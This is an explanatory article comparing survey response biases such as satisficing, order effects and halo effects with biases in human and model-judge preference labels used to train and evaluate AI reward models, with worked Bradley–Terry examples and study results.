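# Survey response biases and their counterparts in AI preference data

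## How survey answers and preference labels are produced

Survey response biases are systematic errors in the answers people give to questionnaires. Unlike random errors, they push answers in the same direction, so asking more people does not remove them. These errors matter to AI developers, who train and test their models on similar answers, called preference labels. A preference label records a judgment that one AI response is better than another, or a rating of a single response. In the best-known training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect these labels from people, fit a second model to predict them, and then train the language model to write responses that the second model scores highly. If the labelers favor long answers, the language model may learn to write long answers.

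A satisfaction question and a preference task look much alike. Question 24 of HCAHPS's national *Hospital Experience Survey* (2024) asks former patients of US hospitals for an overall rating of the hospital. The scores are public, and HCAHPS (2024) presents them as a valid basis for comparing hospitals nationally. The preference task comes from *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), in which the chipmaker NVIDIA released more than 40,000 labelled comparisons for anyone to train on.

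| | Hospital survey | Preference task |
|---|---|---|
| Object of judgment | The patient's own stay | Two responses to one prompt, from two different models |
| Options | 0 ("worst hospital possible") to 10 ("best hospital possible") | Response 1 slightly better, better or much better; the same for Response 2; or neither valid |
| Who answers | A sample of former patients, who may decline | Three to five annotators per pair, from a pool of over 6,400 |
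| Effort | About 8 minutes for 32 questions | Reading both responses, then a justification of 10 to 50 words |
| Use | A public score for the hospital | Training data for a model that scores responses |

### Four steps to an answer

In *Background Papers*, for a seminar of survey researchers and cognitive scientists, Tourangeau, Bradburn and colleagues gave an early account of how people answer survey questions. Their example is a respondent asked whether they have seen a doctor in the past two weeks. The respondent first has to understand the question (comprehension). Some will take "two weeks" to mean this calendar week and the last, and others the fourteen days up to today. The respondent then searches their memory (retrieval), where two similar visits may have merged into one. Next, they judge from what they recall whether the visit fell inside the period or just before it (integration).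 People tend to remember emotionally charged events as more recent than they were. Finally, the respondent fits the judgment to the available answers (mapping), and may leave out something embarrassing or wonder whether a phone call counts as a visit.

*Cognitive processes underlying context effects in attitude measurement* describes an answer to an opinion question as the product of the same four stages, and adds that earlier questions can affect each stage.

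Comparing two AI responses also takes these steps. Comprehension can differ between annotators. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that one annotator may read "helpful" as informative and another as emotionally supportive. Retrieval means reading the responses and checking them against what one knows or can find; Wang and colleagues let their annotators search the internet but barred them from using language models. Integration means weighing, for example, a factual slip against a clearer explanation. Then the annotator has to decide whether the result is "better" or only "slightly better", and this step also affects the data. In the NVIDIA set, annotators from one vendor mostly chose "better" for one response or the other, while those from a second vendor clustered near the middle. Wang and colleagues suspect that the vendors trained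 people differently, though the second vendor's prompts may also have been easier.

In *Response strategies for coping with the cognitive demands of attitude measures* (1991), the psychologist Jon Krosnick proposed that when a good answer would take substantial effort, some respondents satisfice, meaning they settle for an acceptable one. Satisficing affects the retrieval and integration steps. Respondents may search memory only partly or in a biased way, or they may skip both steps and just pick an answer. They rely instead on whatever is easiest, such as the first reasonable option, the most recent memory, or a habit of saying yes. They still complete the mapping step, because they tick a box either way, so a satisficed answer looks like any other in the data.

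*Insights from Survey Methodology can Improve Training Data* (Eckman, Plank and Kreuter, 2024) reviews evidence of such shortcuts. Eye-tracking studies show that respondents do not read every option in tick-all-that-apply questions. Shortcuts become more common as a survey gets longer, and respondents tend not to read the instructions. *The survey response process from a cognitive viewpoint* (Tourangeau, 2018) treats satisficing as a useful supplement to the four-step account because that account does little to explain why people would stop trying.

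Annotators have many opportunities to satisfice. The average item in the NVIDIA data has about 2,600 characters of earlier conversation and two responses of about 1,700 characters each, so an annotator has roughly a thousand words to read before making one choice. The written justification presumably discourages the least careful choices, but an annotator can also write one for a choice made at a glance.

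### From a label to a score

Wang and colleagues combine several annotators' labels into one score for each pair. They first discard any pair that even one annotator marked as having no valid response. They then keep the three labels that agree best, drop the pair if those three are more than two points apart, and otherwise average them. They keep pairs that average to a tie in the public data but don't use them for training.

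The surviving pairs go to a reward model, a model that gives each response a score which later training tries to raise. Developers usually build it, as Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains, by adding a small layer to a language model so that it outputs one number instead of text. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model. It starts from the assumption that every item has some positive strength *p*, and that a judge prefers item 1 to item 2 with probability *p*₁/(*p*₁ + *p*₂). Writing each strength as *e* raised to a score *r* turns this into

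P(1 beats 2) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

If the reward model scores one response 1.5 and the other 0.5, the difference is 1. Since σ(1) is about 0.73, the model predicts that raters will prefer the first response 73% of the time. Scores of 11.5 and 10.5 would give the same prediction, because only the difference matters. Training penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the raters' choice. The penalty is 0.31 if they chose the first response and 1.31 if they chose the second, in which case training moves the two scores closer together or reverses their order. This standard form ignores how strong the preference was. Lambert notes that some early projects asked annotators to use an eight-point scale but still reduced the answer to which response was preferred.

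The formula has no term for why a response won, so the reward model cannot distinguish a bias among raters from a real difference in quality. Suppose two responses are equally good but one is longer, and 60 of 100 raters pick the longer one because it looks more thorough. The scores that best fit these votes differ by ln(60/40), or about 0.41, in favour of the longer response.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, distinguish harmless from harmful deviations. The usual reading of the Bradley–Terry model assumes one stable preference with noise around it. If raters deviate from that preference independently and in all directions, the errors average out as a developer collects more labels, but a deviation in a common direction remains however many there are. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest stress among annotators as a possible common cause. They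 have no data for this hypothesis yet, but the argument holds for any shared leaning. It does not address the further problem that some raters answer without a settled opinion.

### Three kinds of rater

"Rater" here means whoever gives the label, and there are three kinds.

Paid annotators supplied all of the labels in the NVIDIA set. They work through vendors such as Scale AI and follow written guidelines. For some subjects, they need a relevant degree or work experience.

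Some preference labels come from people using AI products. ChatGPT has at times shown users two responses and asked which is better, the public site Arena lets visitors vote between two models or declare a tie, and many products put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each reply. These users have no guidelines and bring their own expectations. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) found that users' evaluations of language models reflected those expectations more than the models' performance.

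The third kind of rater is a model judge, a language model prompted to rate or compare responses in place of a person. Model judges have labelled whole training sets, including UltraFeedback and Nectar, two widely used collections from 2023 that were annotated by GPT-4.

Some bias tests for model judges do not apply to reward models, though the two are easily confused. A judge can see both responses at once and may favour whichever comes first, whereas a reward model typically scores each response alone, so there is no order to favour. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found that five of nine bias tests designed for model judges did not apply to a reward model, because they changed the order of the responses or referred to them by label.

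### Where the comparison with surveys holds

Eckman, Plank and Kreuter, two of them survey methodologists, argue that labelling tasks look like web surveys and, like them, depend on accurate answers from people who represent the relevant population. At least one experiment directly supports this comparison. Survey researchers know that separate yes/no questions yield better data than a single list where people tick all that apply, because people consider each option on its own. Kern and colleagues randomly assigned annotators to mark tweets for hate speech and offensive language on one screen or on two. Annotators who used two screens flagged more of both, and models trained on their labels performed better.

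Labeling differs from answering a survey in three ways that affect bias. First, a survey estimates what a population thinks, so a biased question produces a wrong number about that population. Labels train a model to follow a pattern, which it then applies to responses no rater has seen, so a small leaning in the labels becomes a general rule. Second, a survey asks many different questions and then ends, whereas a rater repeats one task, often until they choose to stop. Raters can become more skilled or more bored as they go, and Eckman and colleagues found that research has not yet settled which effect is stronger. Third, surveys mostly ask people about themselves, while raters judge something outside themselves. A rater can be factually wrong about whether a program has a bug, but a patient can seldom be wrong about their satisfaction with a hospital. RLHF labels fall between these cases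 because "which response is more helpful?" asks about something outside the rater but is largely a matter of opinion, and opinion questions are the most open to influence from wording and context.

The comparison with survey respondents holds even less well when the judge is a language model. Satisficing explains a bias by the effort it saves, but fatigue cannot explain a model's bias on its thousandth comparison. The model may still show the same bias because it learned from text and labels that people wrote, in which case its answers resemble a respondent's but the process that produced them does not.

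### Inherited, enlarged or new

A bias in a reward model or a model judge may have come from people or arisen without them. It is inherited if the human labels also contain it, enlarged if the model shows more of it than the labels do, and new if human raters lack it. Later training against a reward model can strengthen a bias further.

Telling whether a reward model inherited a bias from its training labels or enlarged it requires humans and models to judge the same items. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) shows why. It studied reward models trained on Skywork, a popular collection of preference data. In a sample of that data, when only one of two responses used a list or similar structure, the label favoured that response 65.5% of the time. In the experiments, the models favoured the structured response in 89.5% of pairs. The gap between these figures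 doesn't establish that the models enlarged the bias, because the figures come from different pairs. The experimental pairs were rewritten so that little besides structure varied, and on them the models disagreed with the majority of human raters only about 15% of the time. People must therefore also have preferred the structured response in most of those pairs, so the preference for lists looks more inherited than the gap suggests. Even the 65.5% doesn't reflect human judgment alone, since Skywork combines data labelled by people with data labelled by models.

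In ordinary data, longer responses often have more lists and jargon, so a correlation between preference and any one of these features also reflects the others. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore had a language model exaggerate one feature of a response, then rewrite the result back to normal, so that both versions were model rewrites. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. The baseline is the share of pairs in which the human majority preferred the exaggerated version, and a model's share on the same pairs counts as excessive only relative to that baseline. With 100 pairs, chance can move a share near one half by about ten percentage points either way, so small differences from the baseline mean little.

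Without human scores for comparison, a model judge's favouritism can look the same as good judgment. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* had a model judge score work that participants had produced with the help of AI models. The judge gave work done with OpenAI's GPT models an average of 3.85 and work done with Anthropic's Claude models 3.56. Three people who did not know which model had been used scored the same pieces at 3.52 and 3.40. They also rated the GPT work higher, but by 0.12 rather than the judge's 0.29. The judge's larger gap might reflect bias, but the difference between the two gaps was not statistically significant (p = 0.07).

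Comparisons between human and model ratings can mislead even when both rate the same items. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), people and model judges rated 300 responses with the same five statements, one of them about verbosity. Each response had only about three ratings from crowd workers, and random disagreement among them lowers any correlation between their ratings and a feature such as length. A judge could therefore seem more influenced by length than people are merely because its ratings are less noisy. The researchers also picked the 300 responses to cover the full range of the judges' scores, and a wide range tends to make judges and people appear to agree more closely.

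Human judgments are not a gold standard either. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) lists deference to authority among the biases of human annotators, and argues that LLM judges fine-tuned on human evaluations inevitably inherit such biases. A judge that agrees closely with people may be accurate or may share their mistakes. Researchers can find out which when they have an independent check, such as whether a program runs, but they have none for most questions of helpfulness or tone.

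## Order effects and position bias

Researchers can detect order bias without knowing which response is better. If a rater picks the first response shown, and again picks the first one shown after the two are swapped, at least one verdict is wrong. Running the test on a model judge takes only a second query, whereas a person who sees the same pair again may remember it. Most of the direct evidence on order bias therefore concerns models.

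### Two effects known from surveys

An order effect is a change in answers caused by the order of questions, items or options. Survey researchers treat the order of options within a question separately from the order of questions because the two work differently.

Jon Krosnick and Duane Alwin gave the standard account of how option order affects answers in 1987. People who read a list tend to favour options near the top (a primacy effect), because they consider the early options with a fresh mind and may stop at the first acceptable one. People who hear a list tend to favour options near the end (a recency effect), because the interviewer keeps talking and the last options are the easiest to remember. Both effects are forms of satisficing.

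Position bias occurs when an annotator comparing two AI responses favours one because of its slot. The survey account does not firmly predict which response will benefit. Annotators read from a screen, which seems to favour the first response. But AI responses can run to several hundred words, while survey options are usually short phrases. By the time annotators finish the second response, they may remember it better than the first, much as people do when they hear survey options read aloud.

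Question order matters because an earlier question changes what people have in mind when they answer a later one. If a hospital survey asks about noise at night just before it asks for an overall rating, patients who slept badly may give noise more weight, which moves their overall rating towards the earlier answer (assimilation). An earlier item can also become a standard of comparison. A mildly rude message may look harmless after a string of threats, so its rating moves away from those before it (contrast). Fatigue is a third order effect, and it depends on how much people have already answered, regardless of content. All three can affect annotators, who may label hundreds of items in a row.

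### Order in human labels

The evidence on item order comes from hate-speech annotation. *Improving Annotation Quality* (Beck, 2025) reports two studies by a team that included Eckman and Kreuter. One varied the screen design, as Kern and colleagues did, and found that the labels depended on it and on the annotator's first language. The other found that annotators became less likely to label a statement hateful or offensive as they completed more items. The effect was statistically significant but small.

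A decline like this could come from fatigue, from contrast with the worst statements so far, or from annotators revising their idea of what counts as hateful. To separate these explanations, one could check whether a label depends on the preceding statement, as contrast implies, or only on how many statements the annotator has already labeled.

The harm from the decline depends on the order in which annotators see the items. If every annotator sees the same order, the late items collect too few flags, and a model trained on the labels learns to treat them as milder than they are. If each annotator gets a different order, the decline spreads evenly over the items and only lowers the overall flag rate. Pairwise preferences should be less affected than ratings, because annotators whose standards drift still apply the same standard to both responses in a pair. However, tired annotators might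 rely more on the position of the responses.

The most detailed figures on how option order affects human annotators come from *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), a predecessor of the NVIDIA dataset described earlier. The researchers collected labels in much the same way, again averaging the three that agreed best for each pair. Annotators first rated each response from 1 to 5 on helpfulness and four other qualities, then chose between the two. The researchers did not allow ties because they wanted annotators to look closely at small differences.

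On these averages, the second response won 41.6% of tasks and the first won 36.5%. In the other 22%, the labels averaged to zero. Wang and colleagues suggest that annotators may favour the response they read last, or that the sampling may have been uneven and placed stronger models in the second slot more often.

The helpfulness ratings can't distinguish between these explanations. The second response scored higher in 39.3% of tasks and the first in 33.9%, but annotators saw both responses when rating them, so position could have influenced the ratings too. The strength of the preferences is slightly more informative. Most of the gap in preferences comes from "slightly better" verdicts, at 18.5% for the second response and 14.8% for the first. Among stronger preferences, the figures are 23.1% and 21.7%. If strong models appeared more often in the second slot, that should also produce more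 clear wins, so the pattern fits a habit of breaking near-ties by position somewhat better. This evidence is indirect, and only an experiment that shows the same pairs in both orders could settle the question.

In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026) combined votes from Arena, the public comparison site, with two other collections of human preferences, 27,734 pairs in all. They shuffled the two responses in each pair after people had voted, and the preferred response came second almost exactly half the time. This figure doesn't measure position bias, because shuffling would have produced a result near 50% even if every Arena visitor had voted for the response on the left. To measure position bias among Arena's visitors, someone would have to count votes by the side on which the site displayed each response.

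The shuffled data can show position bias in the study's three model judges, because the judges saw the responses in the shuffled order. GPT-5.1 preferred the second response in 53.1% of pairs, Gemini 3 Flash in 52.1% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 61.2%. With so many pairs, chance cannot explain even the smallest of these departures from 50%.

### Model judges in both orders

Random placement reveals a judge's average bias toward one position. Showing the judge every pair twice, once in each order, also reveals how many individual verdicts depend on the order. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) did this with twelve model judges and 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages. The judges compared each pair on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality, and could declare a tie. The table gives the average result and the results for five of the twelve judges,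 as percentages of comparisons.

| Judge | First slot won in both orders | Second slot won in both orders | Moved between a tie and a preference | Verdict unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.7 | 3.5 | 19.7 | 31.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 22.1 | 6.7 | 4.2 | 67.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 14.1 | 78.0 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 2.2 | 1.1 | 9.9 | 86.8 |
| GPT-5 | 1.0 | 6.1 | 9.7 | 83.2 |
| Average of all twelve | 15.0 | 4.2 | 16.0 | 64.8 |

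The average lean towards the first slot comes mainly from small or older models. GPT-5 leans slightly the other way. All twelve judges date from 2024 or 2025, so the average probably overstates the problem for current leading models.

A judge's overall preference for one slot and how often its verdicts change when the order is swapped need separate measures. DeepSeek-V3 favours neither slot overall, yet the swap changes more than a fifth of its verdicts, which a count of how often each slot wins would have missed. The last column also makes the judges look somewhat more consistent than they are, because a tie in both orders counts as an unchanged verdict.

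Excluding ties, the human annotators in PRIMEAPE also preferred the first response, A, in 58% to 64% of judgments on every criterion except safety. But a single annotator labelled each pair, in one order, so these figures are ambiguous in the same way as those from HelpSteer2, which lean towards the second slot. Neither dataset establishes whether people favour one slot or, if they do, which one.

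Position matters more when the two candidates are close. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four language models summarise 200 science articles from the *Guardian*, each to about a tenth of its original length. Four model judges then compared the summaries in both orders and had to pick a winner each time. The share of pairs in which a judge chose the same position both times ranged from 24% for GPT-OSS-120b to 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1.

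These flip rates should be compared with those of a judge that chose at random on every call, which would pick the same slot twice in half of all pairs, split evenly between the two slots. When the article came before the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1's total was close to that, but it chose the first slot twice in 52% of pairs and the second slot twice in 1%, a strong bias toward the first slot.

The direction changed when the researchers put the article after the summaries. DeepSeek-V3.1 then chose the second slot both times in 25.5% of pairs and the first slot both times in 7%. Across the four judges and two layouts, the slot next to the article had the higher rate in seven of eight cases. So a judge that seems to show primacy may only be favouring whichever response is next to the source text. PRIMEAPE's prompts put the instruction before both responses, which would fit its average lean towards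 the first slot, but its researchers did not test this by moving the instruction.

Zarei and colleagues suggest that judges fall back on position when they cannot tell the summaries apart. The idea is plausible, but their test gives it little direct support. If it were right, one might expect the flipped pairs to be more alike than the others, but they were almost indistinguishable from the rest on two measures of similarity. The test doesn't rule the idea out either, because two summaries can be similar in wording but differ in quality.

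Other judges consistently favour the second slot. In *BayesJudge*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) showed three models pairs of news summaries in both orders, with ties allowed. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the second slot both times in 794 pairs and the first slot both times in one. The counts were 273 and 27 for GPT-4o-mini, and 68 and 38 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

GPT-4o-mini appears in all three of these swap experiments, but the direction of its bias varies. It favours the first slot in PRIMEAPE and the second slot in both sets of news summaries, including both layouts that Zarei and colleagues tried. Position bias therefore depends on the model, the prompt and the task, and anyone who changes one of these has to measure the bias again before correcting for it.

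### Lists of scores and lists of criteria

Many prompts that ask a judge to rate a single response contain a rubric, which lists the possible scores and describes what each one means. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* that this is a multiple-choice question, so the order of the scores could affect the judge's choice, as option order can in surveys.

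Scores are ordinarily listed in a fixed order, so when a judge often picks the last option, it is unclear whether it favors the last position or rates the responses a 5 on their merits. The researchers rotated the list through ten orders so that each score appeared in each position exactly twice. A judge that relied only on the score descriptions would therefore pick each position 20% of the time. On a set of news summaries, Gemma-3-27B picked the last position 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B favored the first position, picking it 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%. The larger GPT-OSS-120B was close to even. Telling the judges to ignore the order hardly helped, but adding worked examples for the two ends of the scale reduced the bias by about a third.

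Position bias affects which response wins. Xu and colleagues had each judge score four candidate responses per prompt, ten times with rotated rubrics and ten times with the usual one. The top candidate differed between the two sets on 15% to 41% of prompts. Position bias probably doesn't explain all of this, since GPT-OSS-120B, which shows very little of it, still changed its top candidate on 21% to 38% of prompts. When candidates are close, small changes in their scores can reorder them.

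The same study found a counterpart to question-order effects in models. Some prompts ask for scores on several criteria at once, such as coherence, fluency and relevance. When the researchers changed only the order of the criteria, the score depended on the criterion's position in the list in 58 of 60 combinations of judge and criterion. The gap between a criterion's highest- and lowest-scoring positions averaged 0.2 to 0.5 points on a five-point scale, depending on the judge and dataset, and reached 0.8 points at most. Fatigue can't be the cause, but something like assimilation or contrast could be, because a language model writes its scores one after another and each score becomes part of the text from which it produces the next.

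### Adding an order term

The Bradley–Terry model, which turns a difference between two scores into the probability of a preference, has room for position bias. Let r₁ and r₂ be the scores of the responses in the first and second slot, and add an order term δ:

P(first slot wins) = σ(r₁ − r₂ − δ).

A positive δ means that the second slot has an advantage. When the two responses are equally good, δ is the natural logarithm of the odds that the second one wins. HelpSteer2's decisive verdicts give δ = ln(41.6/36.5), or about 0.13. For an evenly matched pair, this raises the second response's chance of winning from 50% to about 53%.

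This calculation assumes that the two slots held equally good responses on average, which Wang and colleagues could not guarantee. It also treats every pair as evenly matched. In a lopsided pair, the better response wins almost regardless of its slot, so a dataset with many such pairs needs a somewhat larger δ to produce the same overall gap. If we again treat every pair as evenly matched, the shuffled pairs of Wedgwood and colleagues give a δ of 0.08 for Gemini 3 Flash, 0.12 for GPT-5.1 and 0.46 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

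Zhang and colleagues fit an order term, β, directly. It has the same effect on the log-odds as a δ of −2β, so their estimates of −0.11, −0.57 and −2.35 correspond to a δ of 0.22 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 1.14 for GPT-4o-mini and 4.70 for Claude Haiku 4.5. If a response scores one point higher than its rival, an unbiased rater would prefer it 73% of the time. The table shows how often that response wins under three of the order terms, ignoring ties.

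| Source of the order term | δ | Better response shown first | Better response shown second | Average of both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 annotators | 0.13 | 70% | 76% | 73% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.14 | 47% | 89% | 68% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.70 | 2% | 99.7% | 51% |

When placement is random, a reward model learns from the last column. It scores each response alone, so it cannot learn a preference for a slot. Instead, the order effect makes the better response win less often in the training labels than it should. This is negligible with an order term as small as HelpSteer2's, but with Claude Haiku 4.5's, the labels for this pair are close to random, and training on them would teach the reward model almost nothing about which response is better.

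If placement isn't random, position bias skews the comparison as well as adding noise. Suppose a developer always puts a new model's responses in the second slot and an old model's in the first. A rater who favours the second slot will make the new model look better, and the reward model will learn to give higher scores to whatever distinguishes the new model's style.

No statistical method can repair that dataset afterwards. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026) work out in *DIAL* when the order term, δ, can be separated from the scores. The simplest case is a pair that a judge has seen in both orders. If d is the score of response X minus the score of response Y, the log-odds of X winning are d − δ when X comes first and d + δ when X comes second. Their average is d, and half their difference is δ.

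Even without repeated pairs, the order term can be recovered from a loop of comparisons. Suppose a judge compares A with B, B with C, and C with A, with the response named first always in the first slot. Adding the three log-odds cancels the scores and leaves −3δ. In the developer's dataset, every comparison puts an old model in the first slot and a new one in the second, so the order terms cancel along with the scores in any loop. Raising all the new models' scores by a fixed amount therefore fits the data exactly as well as a position bias of that size.

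Cai and colleagues also show why averaging the two orders does not remove the bias. In the table, GPT-4o-mini prefers the better response 68% of the time on average, rather than the 73% expected without the bias. The average still favours the better response but understates the size of the preference, especially when the bias is strong. Fitting δ as a separate term recovers the full preference.

A test on real data used five judges that are sensitive to order and kept only 5% of the comparisons in the reversed order. A ranking that did not account for the judge or the order became markedly worse at predicting people's choices, while the version with an order term for each judge stayed stable. However, the method has no order term for people. It treats human comparisons as the standard, so if people favour one position and the placement is uneven, the standard will include their bias.

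### What swapping repairs

Most evaluators ask the judge twice, with the responses swapped, rather than fit an order term. They accept a winner only if both verdicts agree. Suppose the judge always gives the same answer to the same prompt. If the score difference d is larger in size than the order term δ, the same response wins in both orders, so position did not decide the verdict. If d is smaller, whichever response is in the favoured slot wins, and the evaluator records a tie. The judge may still have preferred one response, but the two verdicts don't show which one.

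When a judge has a small order term, swapping the responses loses only near-ties. Claude Haiku 4.5 has an order term δ of 4.70, so a response wins from both slots only if it is so much better that an unbiased rater would choose it at least 99% of the time. Swapping prevents this judge from rewarding the wrong response for its position, but few comparisons produce a winner.

Verdicts that stay the same when the options are swapped seem coherent. Zarei and colleagues looked for cycles, in which a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Among sets of three summaries where all three verdicts stayed the same, at most 1.7% contained a cycle. But in the worst case, DeepSeek-V3.1 with the article first, only 117 of 800 sets met that condition.

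In six of eight settings in the same study, letting judges declare a tie was enough on its own to increase the share of pairs on which their verdicts differed between the two orders. With the article first, GPT-5-mini reversed its preference less often, but it often declared a tie in one order and a winner in the other, and its total disagreement rose from 27% to 39%. DeepSeek-V3.1 almost never declared a tie, yet its disagreement rose from 53% to 70%, so mentioning ties in the prompt was enough to change its choices.

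The researchers got better results when judges assessed one criterion at a time, wrote an analysis of the summaries before choosing, and could declare a tie. Disagreement between the two orders fell by 44% to 65% compared with judging by criterion without the analysis or the tie option. Most of the agreement consisted of ties. Judges declared a tie in both orders in 51% to 67% of cases and named the same winner in both orders in only 9% to 29%. When they wrote the analysis but could not declare a tie, they named the same winner in both orders in 37% to 73% of cases.

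Whether this is an improvement depends on how many of the summaries really were equally good. The study has no human judgments, so it can't show whether the ties are correct or hide differences that a reader would notice. If an evaluator reports only the rate of agreement between orders, a judge that always answers "tie" will look perfect. Zarei and colleagues therefore recommend reporting, alongside any figure for disagreement, how often the same response wins in both orders.

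The choice also matters for training data. HelpSteer2 dropped pairs whose labels averaged to zero. A developer who does the same with split verdicts from a model judge will lose mostly close pairs, from which a reward model could learn fine distinctions. Counting a split verdict as half a vote for each response keeps these pairs, but it moves the two responses' scores closer together even where the judge had a preference.

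Rubrics need more than one swap because a list of five scores has many possible orders, but a few orders are usually enough. Xu and colleagues found that averaging over ten rotated orders brought judges' scores closer to human ratings, mainly for judges with a strong bias. Three orders gave 70% of that gain, and random orders worked about as well as balanced ones. Asking ten times with the same order gave only 8% of the gain, which suggests that the benefit comes from varying the order rather than from repetition.

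Swapping the order of the responses does not correct a bias toward a property of the responses themselves, such as length. Most of PRIMEAPE's judges also chose the longer response more often than people did.

A developer can get much of the benefit of showing both orders without asking any human annotator to judge the same pair twice. Datasets like HelpSteer2 already collect several labels per pair, so half of the annotators could see the responses in reverse order. Any shared preference for the first or second position would then mostly cancel out within each pair, and comparing the two halves would show how large the human position bias is.

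## Halo effects between rated qualities

Some preference datasets, such as HelpSteer2, include ratings of separate qualities as well as an overall choice. A developer can learn more from separate ratings than from a single verdict, provided that each rating reflects the quality it is meant to measure. A halo effect occurs when a rater's overall impression, or one striking quality, influences the ratings of other qualities. For example, a rater may give a well-written response a high score for accuracy without checking any of its facts.

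### From air cadets to a Belgian lecturer

The psychologist Edward Thorndike named the halo effect in 1920, after noticing how closely ratings of different traits followed one another. *Procedures in employment psychology*, an early textbook, gives Thorndike's figures for one judge who rated 137 aviation cadets. The judge's ratings of intelligence correlated at 0.58 with leadership, 0.51 with physique and 0.64 with character, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Intelligence and physique seem unlikely to be that closely related, but the figures alone can't rule it out.

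An experiment can test for a halo effect by changing one quality and holding the others fixed. In *The Halo Effect*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) showed each of 118 students one of two filmed interviews with the same lecturer, a Belgian with a marked accent. He was warm and respectful towards students in one interview, and cold and distrustful in the other. Most students who saw the warm version found his appearance and mannerisms appealing, and most who saw the cold version found them irritating. About half of the first group liked his accent, but very few of the second did.

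The lecturer might have smiled more when playing the warm part, so Nisbett and Wilson showed both films without sound to 34 other students. These students rated his appearance and mannerisms almost the same in the two versions. The silent films couldn't show whether his accent also stayed the same, so the accent result is less secure.

Most of the students who were asked denied that liking or disliking the lecturer had affected their other ratings. Those who had seen the cold version tended to believe the reverse, that his looks, manner and accent had made them like him less. A rater can sincerely give the wrong reason, so written justifications like those in the NVIDIA data are unlikely to expose a halo effect.

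### Why correlated ratings do not prove halo

Good responses are often good in several ways. A model that gets its facts right probably also follows instructions and writes clearly, so an unbiased rater's scores for these qualities will correlate. Psychologists call this real correlation "true halo" and the extra correlation that raters add "illusory halo."

A small calculation shows why the two are hard to separate. Suppose that two qualities each have a variance of 1 and a true correlation of *c*. A rater adds the same general impression to both ratings, and this impression has variance *v* and is unrelated to either quality. Without any other error, the ratings correlate at

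(c + v)/(1 + v).

If c is 0.4 and v is 0.25, the result is 0.52. A rater with no halo would produce the same figure if the true correlation were 0.52. To measure halo, researchers have to find how much correlation remains after accounting for true quality.

One way to measure a halo effect is to include a quality that should be unrelated to the others. Cannon and Cipriani (2023), in *Quantifying halo effects in students’ evaluation of teaching*, did this with course evaluations from an Italian university. One question asked whether students could see, hear and find a seat in the lecture room. The university allocated rooms roughly at random and teachers could not ask to move, so good teachers should not have had better rooms. Yet the answers about rooms correlated with the answers about other aspects of the course, with coefficients of 0.26 to 0.34. Students who mark everything generously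 would also produce some correlation, so a measure of halo should allow for how lenient each rater is.

The room question also let the researchers compare ratings with the size of the room relative to enrolment. On the larger campus, the other answers on the questionnaire explained 42% of the variation in room ratings, and adding room size raised this to 65%. On the smaller campus, room size explained almost none of the variation. The samples were small (37 and 24 observations), but the result for the larger campus suggests that ratings with a clear halo can still carry information about the thing rated.

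*Evidence of halo effects in student evaluations of communication instruction* (2002) also used items unrelated to teaching. These items correlated somewhat more strongly with the teaching ratings when they came at the end of the survey, so question order may affect the size of a halo.

For most qualities of an AI response, nobody has an independent measure like room size, so researchers have to estimate true quality from the ratings themselves, and the result depends on how they do it. Saal, Downey and Lahey (1980) found that researchers disagreed about how to define several criteria of rating quality, and even more about which statistics to use for them.

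### Assertive wording and missed errors

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) reports two experiments that changed one quality of AI responses and looked for effects on ratings of their other qualities. In the first, annotators sometimes saw a response that the same model had written for a different prompt. Such a response should be no less factual than usual, and the instructions told annotators to judge factual accuracy regardless of the request. Annotators correctly marked these responses down for relevance, but they also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in them.

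Ratings of repetition, refusal and formatting were not affected in the same way. Annotators agreed closely on whether a response refused to answer, which is easy to see, and least on factual errors, which take effort to check. This fits the idea that raters rely on a general impression when they don't know the answer, though some annotators may have misread the instructions and counted a mismatch with the prompt as a factual error.

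The second experiment varied tone. The researchers used hidden instructions to tell five language models to answer cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively, as if very knowledgeable. Crowdworkers, who were told to check claims on Wikipedia or Google, marked whether each response contained a factual error. The researchers then checked 300 of the responses themselves. The table excludes refusals, which the cautious instruction made much more common.

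| Instruction to the model | Crowdworkers found a factual error in | Researchers found a factual error in |
|---|---|---|
| Answer cautiously | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Answer authoritatively | 2.2% | 24.6% |

As the tone became more confident, the researchers found more errors and the crowdworkers found fewer. Crowdworkers flagged errors in more than half as many cautious responses as the researchers did, but in fewer than a tenth as many authoritative ones. The cautious responses probably contained fewer errors because they were shorter and made fewer claims.

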